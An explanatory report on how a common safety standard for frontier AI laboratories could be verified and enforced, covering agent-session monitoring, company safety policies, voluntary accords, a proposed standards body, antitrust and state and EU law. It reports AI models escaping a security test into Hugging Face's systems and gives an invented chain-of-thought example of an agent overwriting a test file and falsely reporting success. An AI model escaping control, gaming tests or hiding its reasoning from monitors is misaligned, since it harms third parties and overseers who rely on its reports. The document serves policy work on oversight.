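# Verifying and Enforcing a Common Safety Standard Across Frontier AI Laboratories

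## What is a common safety standard for frontier AI, and what makes it hold?

A common safety standard for frontier AI is a set of practices that every frontier laboratory would follow, worded precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether each one does. Frontier laboratories are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The practices are meant to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A loss of control has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called for stronger standards across the industry.

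Each of these companies already has its own safety rules, but they lack a shared set and a way to know whether the others follow it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, which put it at some competitive disadvantage, and says it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had just proposed shared standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Their proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

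A standard, an audit, a certificate and a law are different things, though news reports often confuse them. A standard is a text that sets out what to do and to what level. In an audit, somebody compares what a company did with what it should have done and reports the result. A certificate is confirmation, from a body that others have agreed to trust, that a company or product meets the standard, and that body can withdraw it. A law is a rule that a state can enforce with fines, lawsuits or bans. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside audits but, as the National Law Review points out, sets neither qualifications for the auditors nor methods of testing.

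### The five parts of an enforceable standard

An enforceable standard needs a rule, a measure of how well a company follows it, evidence, someone to check the evidence, and a consequence for failing. These parts depend on one another, which is easiest to see with a simple rule, such as requiring a monitor to read every internal agent session.

An agent is a model that works by itself over many steps, for instance writing and running code or using websites. A session is one such piece of work from assignment to finish, and an internal session takes place inside the laboratory, where staff often run models that the public has never seen. The monitor is usually another AI model, which reads the record of the session and flags what looks harmful. OpenAI already does something close to this, monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its November 2026 post *Managing frontier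 AI risk*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described in August how classifiers (programs that sort activity into suspicious and not suspicious) pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, reasoning and actions.

The main problem with the rule itself is that its terms can be read in different ways. For example, it is unclear whether a training exercise counts as a "session". In one of the OpenAI incidents that InfoCom lists, an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. A laboratory that took "session" to mean ordinary use by staff could leave out every training run and still claim to comply. If laboratories only promised to monitor carefully, with no written rule, none could ever be in breach.

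Even if the laboratories agree that a monitor "reads every session", the standard must also specify how well it reads them. Otherwise a company could have the cheapest model on the market skim each record and flag nothing. The standard therefore needs at least two numbers: the share of sessions that reach the monitor, and the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags. Testers can estimate the second by planting sessions that contain known misbehaviour. For example, a hypothetical laboratory with a million sessions a month and 99% coverage would leave 10,000 unread. If its monitor catches 80% of planted misbehaviour, it would miss roughly a fifth of bad sessions even with perfect coverage. It also matters which number the standard picks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI designed its system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". That is a sensible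 target for speed, but it doesn't apply to sessions that the classifiers miss.

Now the laboratory reports 99.7% monitoring coverage. The monitor's own logs can't verify that figure, because they omit any session that bypassed the monitor. Verifying it requires a separate count of everything that ran, perhaps from the system that allocates computing time, and the people who ran the sessions must not be able to edit that count.

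OpenAI wants to set capability limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. It has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are also hard to compare between laboratories, according to the TechCrunch account that InfoCom cites.

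Someone outside the laboratory also needs to read the records, with enough access to find gaps and an income that does not depend on the findings. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep excellent logs of a failing monitor and nobody else would find out. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These agreements come close to what the rule requires, but they bind only OpenAI.

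Compliance also depends on what happens when the checker finds that a tenth of sessions went unread. If the laboratory can publish the finding, promise to do better and release its next model on schedule, it saves money by skipping sessions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so the saving could be large. A fine would weaken that incentive, and so would a bar on release until coverage recovers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But that kind of lawsuit comes after the incidents, while a penalty tied to the coverage figure would apply when monitoring lapsed, possibly before any agent got out.

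### Why company policies do not add up to a common standard

Many laboratories publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and the protections it will add as models become more dangerous. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. Three policies matter most here: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose latest published version dates from April 2025; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April 2026 edition of the rules for Google DeepMind's models.

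| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a safeguard | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research | "High" capability calls for safeguards before release; "Critical" capability calls for them during development too | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
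| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, with a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee overseeing | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name |

The triggers do have effects. In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time (*Path to Astra*). The model, Astra, met the threshold because it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that classification required safeguards during development.

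But companies set different triggers even for the same danger. For AI that automates AI research, one way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Google's equivalent level requires a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at "approximately comparable" cost. A model that could do all this work at four times the human cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but apparently not Google's.

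The companies' monitoring rules also differ. OpenAI now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. Google lists chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning) as one possible safeguard for models that are sufficiently capable of stealth and of understanding their own situation, and only if an assessment finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without more protection. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs, but it lists this under the automated-research threshold and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. A session that is monitored at one company could therefore go unmonitored at another without either company breaking its own policy.

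Insiders make the decisions at all three companies. Anthropic allows the most outside scrutiny. It commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, and outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their disagreements. However, it must hold a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. A trust with a formal role in Anthropic's governance can also request one. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's framework for its thin governance section and continued reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's framework is not much of a commitment, because its safeguards sections leave out how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

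All three companies also leave themselves room to respond to rivals. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans, but says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. The promise does not cover a rival that is level with Anthropic and careless about safety. When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider that a rival's public model has the same dangerous capability with weaker protection. It also regards its recommended security levels as of limited use unless the entire field applies them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider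 releasing a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

Each company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counted four editions of Google's in 23 months. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

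This is defensible because nobody yet knows exactly which tests and controls the next generation of models will need. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to judge whose arguments are adequate. That seems right but incomplete, because those third parties would need some measure that means the same thing in every laboratory, even if each laboratory chose its own methods for meeting it.

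### The chain of thought as a worked example

One practice comes closer than most to allowing such a measure. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is the chain of thought. Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to repair some software until it passes its tests. The agent might write (the example is invented):

> The date test still fails. Fixing the parser properly means rewriting most of it. But the test only compares my output with a saved file, so I could replace the saved file with whatever my code prints. The instructions say to leave the test folder alone. Probably nobody will look. I'll do that and report that everything passes.

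The agent then changes one file among dozens and reports that all tests pass. A monitor that sees only the actions might well let this through, but one that reads the reasoning can see the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the plan is often there. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models at the time, information passes through a fixed stack of layers for each word, and the only route from the later layers back to the earlier ones is the text the model has written so far. Any long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore use that text as working memory, and by default people can read it. This doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see the plan, because a model can do shorter reasoning without writing it down, and the written part can look harmless when the rest is not.

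People at rival companies already agree on monitoring models' written reasoning, which makes it suitable for a common standard. Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, though they signed as individuals. Altman and Brockman also want the criteria for passing their first capability limit to centre on whether people can still monitor the models. Testers can measure this by having agents misbehave in a trial and counting how often the monitor detects it, and Korbak and colleagues urge developers to converge on standardised tests and publish the results. A laboratory can lose the ability to monitor reasoning if training that rewards tidy-looking reasoning teaches a model to hide what matters, or if a new design moves the reasoning out of the text. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns*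 (2026) reports that researchers raised the second concern about Astra in September 2026, after accounts that its design improves cost and performance by shifting some reasoning into internal computations that nobody can read. OpenAI's chief scientist defended the design and said that the company works to preserve monitoring.

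## What have companies and governments agreed to voluntarily?

Since 2023, the largest AI companies have tried to narrow the gaps between their policies through voluntary agreements. The oldest is an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Three more followed in the autumn of 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, and a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December 2026, none of the four included a penalty for breaking promises, and only the Accord included deadlines for companies.

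### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and it publishes briefs on good practice, including one on chain-of-thought monitoring. The briefs help establish a common rule and a common way to measure compliance. If laboratories all test monitors in roughly the way a brief describes, their results become easier to compare.

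But the briefs do not bind the members, and the Forum does not inspect their records. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, cites a participant in the Forum's work who doubts that such bodies solve much. This person argues that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding a new institution.

### The White House Accord

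The US government tried other arrangements before the Accord. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about the rules. However, they kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether laboratories comply.

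The Accord is at least public. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Alongside Trump, the signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed that every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
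2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking followed several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes from tests.

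The Accord helps a little with wording a rule that a monitor must read every internal agent session. It covers training as well as deployment, so a laboratory could not easily leave out its training runs. But it contains no numbers, so a company that monitors 60% of its sessions and one that monitors 99.9% could both claim to have internal controls. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord also names no common auditor, so the six companies could hire six auditors who test different things.

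Most of the evidence stays inside each company, because the auditor reports to the board committee and nobody has to publish the report. The National Law Review notes that the public may have to take a company's word that it passed the audit. The text also does not specify what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, such as whether it must delay a release.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in xAI's place. According to the White House statement that CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported, the companies agreed to the following:

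| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord more useful, since anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. Oddly, the auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against, although they could help write the standards. It is also unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for all six companies. If each company writes its own, there will still be no common standard.

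Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, puts no agency in charge and sets no legal penalty for missing a date. Its text leaves room to turn the four layers into law later. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which is around the start of February 2027. The last milestones fall just before then, so officials could use the report to record which companies met them.

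### The Paris Call

The Paris Call brought in other governments. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. In the resulting declaration, the signatories committed to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, accept responsibility according to their role, and share warnings and reports of incidents.

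The list of signatories is slightly uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the leaders of those three countries attended, so the Dutch government may have confused attendance with signature. The three may instead have signed late, since the declaration remains open. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

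The missing signatories matter more. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks. Nvidia and xAI appear on neither list. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

Developers made firmer promises on disclosure and shutdown than on independent evaluation. They "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That phrase is clearer than the Accord, where a company could read "deployment" as public release only. But they support, rather than commit to, independent evaluation, and only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A laboratory that already gives evaluators two weeks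 with a finished model could continue that practice unchanged.

The developers only "recognize the importance" of internal governance that requires real-time monitoring. They also "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not promise any specific action on it.

The declaration's commitments on evidence are stronger. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic both published the share of planted misbehaviour that their monitors caught, readers could start to compare them. Governments also commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a company's logs omit some of its sessions.

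Governments and outside evaluators would do the checking. The signatories promise "strict compliance", under the oversight of national authorities, with safety standards that those authorities establish or recognise. In a country with no such standards, that promise requires nothing. The published texts differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

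The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties, or shared limit on how much risk a model may pose. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### SAFA and the FINRA model

SAFA could supply some of what these agreements lack, if it is created. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

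The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on the body on 15 September. At first the three wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. By 24 September they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but that is unconfirmed.

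Under the plan, SAFA's main jobs would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certification would fill a gap in the Accord, which lets each company decide who counts as an independent auditor. If the same certified auditors also used the same test at every laboratory, SAFA would provide both a common measure and people to check laboratories against it.

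Much remains undecided, including who would have to take part. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The working group also hasn't decided whether SAFA would run its own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, but some in the group think it lacks the resources to keep up.

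The group was also still discussing who should lead SAFA and had not yet approached everyone on its list. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who runs METR. She has the right expertise, but METR evaluates OpenAI's models under contract, so she would be advising a body that certifies organisations like her own. Stan (2026) found in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

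FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members, which is presumably part of its appeal to the laboratories. But it gets its power from federal law and works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the US public, because federal law requires it | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with membership rules undecided |
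| Who approves the rules | The SEC, for most changes, after public comment | No public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Undecided |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Undecided |
| Who oversees it | The SEC, which can inspect it and change its rules | No public body |

A laboratory could leave SAFA and release its next model immediately, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA to escape a fine generally loses the right to deal with the public. The SEC can also refuse to approve softer FINRA rules, but nobody outside the industry could stop SAFA from lowering its requirements. SAFA would start with only three members, compared with the roughly 3,000 firms FINRA oversees, so the departure of any one could badly damage it.

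Public oversight of a self-regulatory body also protects its members. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body would then be using government power unsupervised. If Congress gave SAFA the power to bar a laboratory from releasing models, it would probably also have to place SAFA under an agency.

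### Should the industry regulate itself?

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that it is much faster than most legislation, since the Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. The signatories also know more about their models than regulators do. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while a general duty to have effective controls and test them independently might last longer. Another argument for self-regulation is that CAISI may be unable to pay for the people and computing power that large-scale testing needs.

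These are good reasons for companies to help design the tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide the pass mark. Suppose that SAFA's three founders monitored 92%, 95% and 99% of their sessions (the figures are invented). All three would already pass a 90% minimum, but a 98% minimum would force two of them to spend more, and those two could outvote the third. They could prefer 90% because they sincerely believed that their own systems were good enough. Having companies pay the auditor creates a similar problem, since even a serious auditor has a reason to keep its client happy.

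Smaller companies worry that the rules will be hard on them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later, which fits that position. An evaluation that costs a few million dollars would be a minor expense for Google but could stop a start-up from releasing a model. SAFA could be both too lenient and too exclusionary if its founders required only the costly measures they already take.

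Meta and Nvidia object to any central body. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and Huang sees safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. Both men could still sign the Accord, because it leaves the controls, the choice of auditor and the board committee to each company.

Their view has some merit, since developers know their own systems best, and if a central body chose a bad test, every laboratory would rely on it. But a developer's poor controls can harm others. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI contained them. Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia profits when laboratories train more models, and large laboratories may profit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

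### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on safety rules also have to comply with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, almost automatically. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

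A common test for monitors, a shared form for incident reports and qualifications for auditors should therefore be fairly safe from antitrust suits. The risk grows when a standard shuts out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring) packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company. If SAFA's founders voted for a rule that kept open models off the market without a sound technical reason, they could face a similar lawsuit.

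Agreements to slow down carry much more legal risk. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release models above a certain capability, a court might see an agreement to limit output and might not accept safety as a justification. Altman and Brockman's shared limits would involve roughly this kind of agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition.

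Trump's signature on the Accord would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity.

There are some ways to reduce the antitrust risk. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work, but the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. In the European Union, a standard is normally acceptable under the Commission's 2023 guidelines if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. The last condition is a problem for SAFA, because a voluntary standard does little to make a reluctant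 laboratory monitor its agents.

Legislation would resolve much of this conflict. US antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a new law, even one that would restrict them all. If Congress then required a test or a delay, each laboratory could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

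## What do laws require, and who can enforce them?

A law on AI safety can hold each company to its own published policy or set one level of safety that every company must reach. As of early December 2026, the US state laws mostly hold companies to their own policies. The European Union's AI Act gives every developer of the most capable models the same broad duties, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. None of these laws sets a minimum share of agent sessions that a laboratory must monitor.

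| Law | Takes effect | Who has the main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", by default those above 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
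| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime while nobody is supervising it, or evades control.

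The law requires the framework to describe ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses third parties, and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. A company could cover the last subject by explaining how it monitors its agents, but the law does not specify how much monitoring the company must do.

Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to write vaguely. If one laboratory promises to monitor 99% of its internal agent sessions and monitors 97%, while another promises "appropriate monitoring" and monitors 60%, only the first has clearly broken the law, even though it monitored more. A company can also lower its promise without an official's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

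SB 53 still gives the frameworks some force, because a company that ignores its own framework can now face a civil penalty. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A laboratory that reported 99.7% coverage while knowing the real figure was 80% would risk a penalty.

Catching a violation would be harder, since nobody routinely inspects the laboratories. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they pick. The law also protects employees who report violations. The attorney general's office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On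 AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the largest known loss of control of 2026, hurt nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions, so the break-in might not have been reportable under the state's main AI safety law.

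New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given all developers a common, though vague, duty, but the final version followed California's disclosure approach instead.

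Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which SB 53 does not. These could give the attorney general much better evidence, with less reliance on whistleblowers and the company's own summaries. However, an audit can only be as strict as the text the auditor applies. If that text is the developer's own framework, the auditor has to report that a company complied even if the promise it kept was weak.

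### The European Union's broader duties

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers whose models carry systemic risk must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

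A Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025 details how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must convince the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on Safety and Security, and Meta refused to sign.

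The Safety and Security chapter creates more uniformity than SB 53. Every signatory must consider the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. Each must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate it. Signatories also share the same deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, even if nobody is hurt.

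But the signatories write their own safety frameworks, including their risk tiers and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so their policies can still differ.

The chapter mentions chains of thought in at least two places. Its list of possible safety measures includes emerging techniques "for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", but companies are free to skip this example. The section on monitoring models after release requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to those models' chains of thought, "if available". Models that are as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. The words "if available" leave a large gap, because the Code does not oblige a laboratory to keep its models' reasoning in readable text, and a laboratory that stopped doing so would have less to hand over.

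The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers of any authority discussed here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The effect of such a fine on a laboratory's behaviour depends partly on how much the laboratory gains by not complying.

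The Commission's authority over models still inside a laboratory is less clear. The duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it could exclude a model that a company never intends to sell.

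### Auditors that no developer has to hire

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws, both about the people who check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organization. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for approval and a procedure for suspending or removing an organization that falls short. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Developers may pay verifiers at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

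AB 1405 covers auditors more generally. It requires a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also describes independence rules, such as a ban on auditors negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

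Neither law requires laboratories to undergo audits. SB 813 is explicit about this, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A laboratory might still hire a verifier to help defend itself in court, because under SB 813 an audit is relevant but not decisive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

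The June version of SB 813 was more ambitious and would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards and review them at least once a year, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill at that stage. A minimum standard would have spelled out what compliance with state law required, and an advanced one would have identified companies that substantially exceeded it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and by September it no longer included the commission or either standard. The bill now provides only a way to approve auditors, with working groups to identify standards they might use.

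This was a significant loss for a common standard, because the law as enacted does little to stop two approved verifiers from using different tests. Verifiers must at least report their methods to the state every year, so officials will be able to see how much those methods differ.

### The suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, without waiting for the newer laws. He alleged that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

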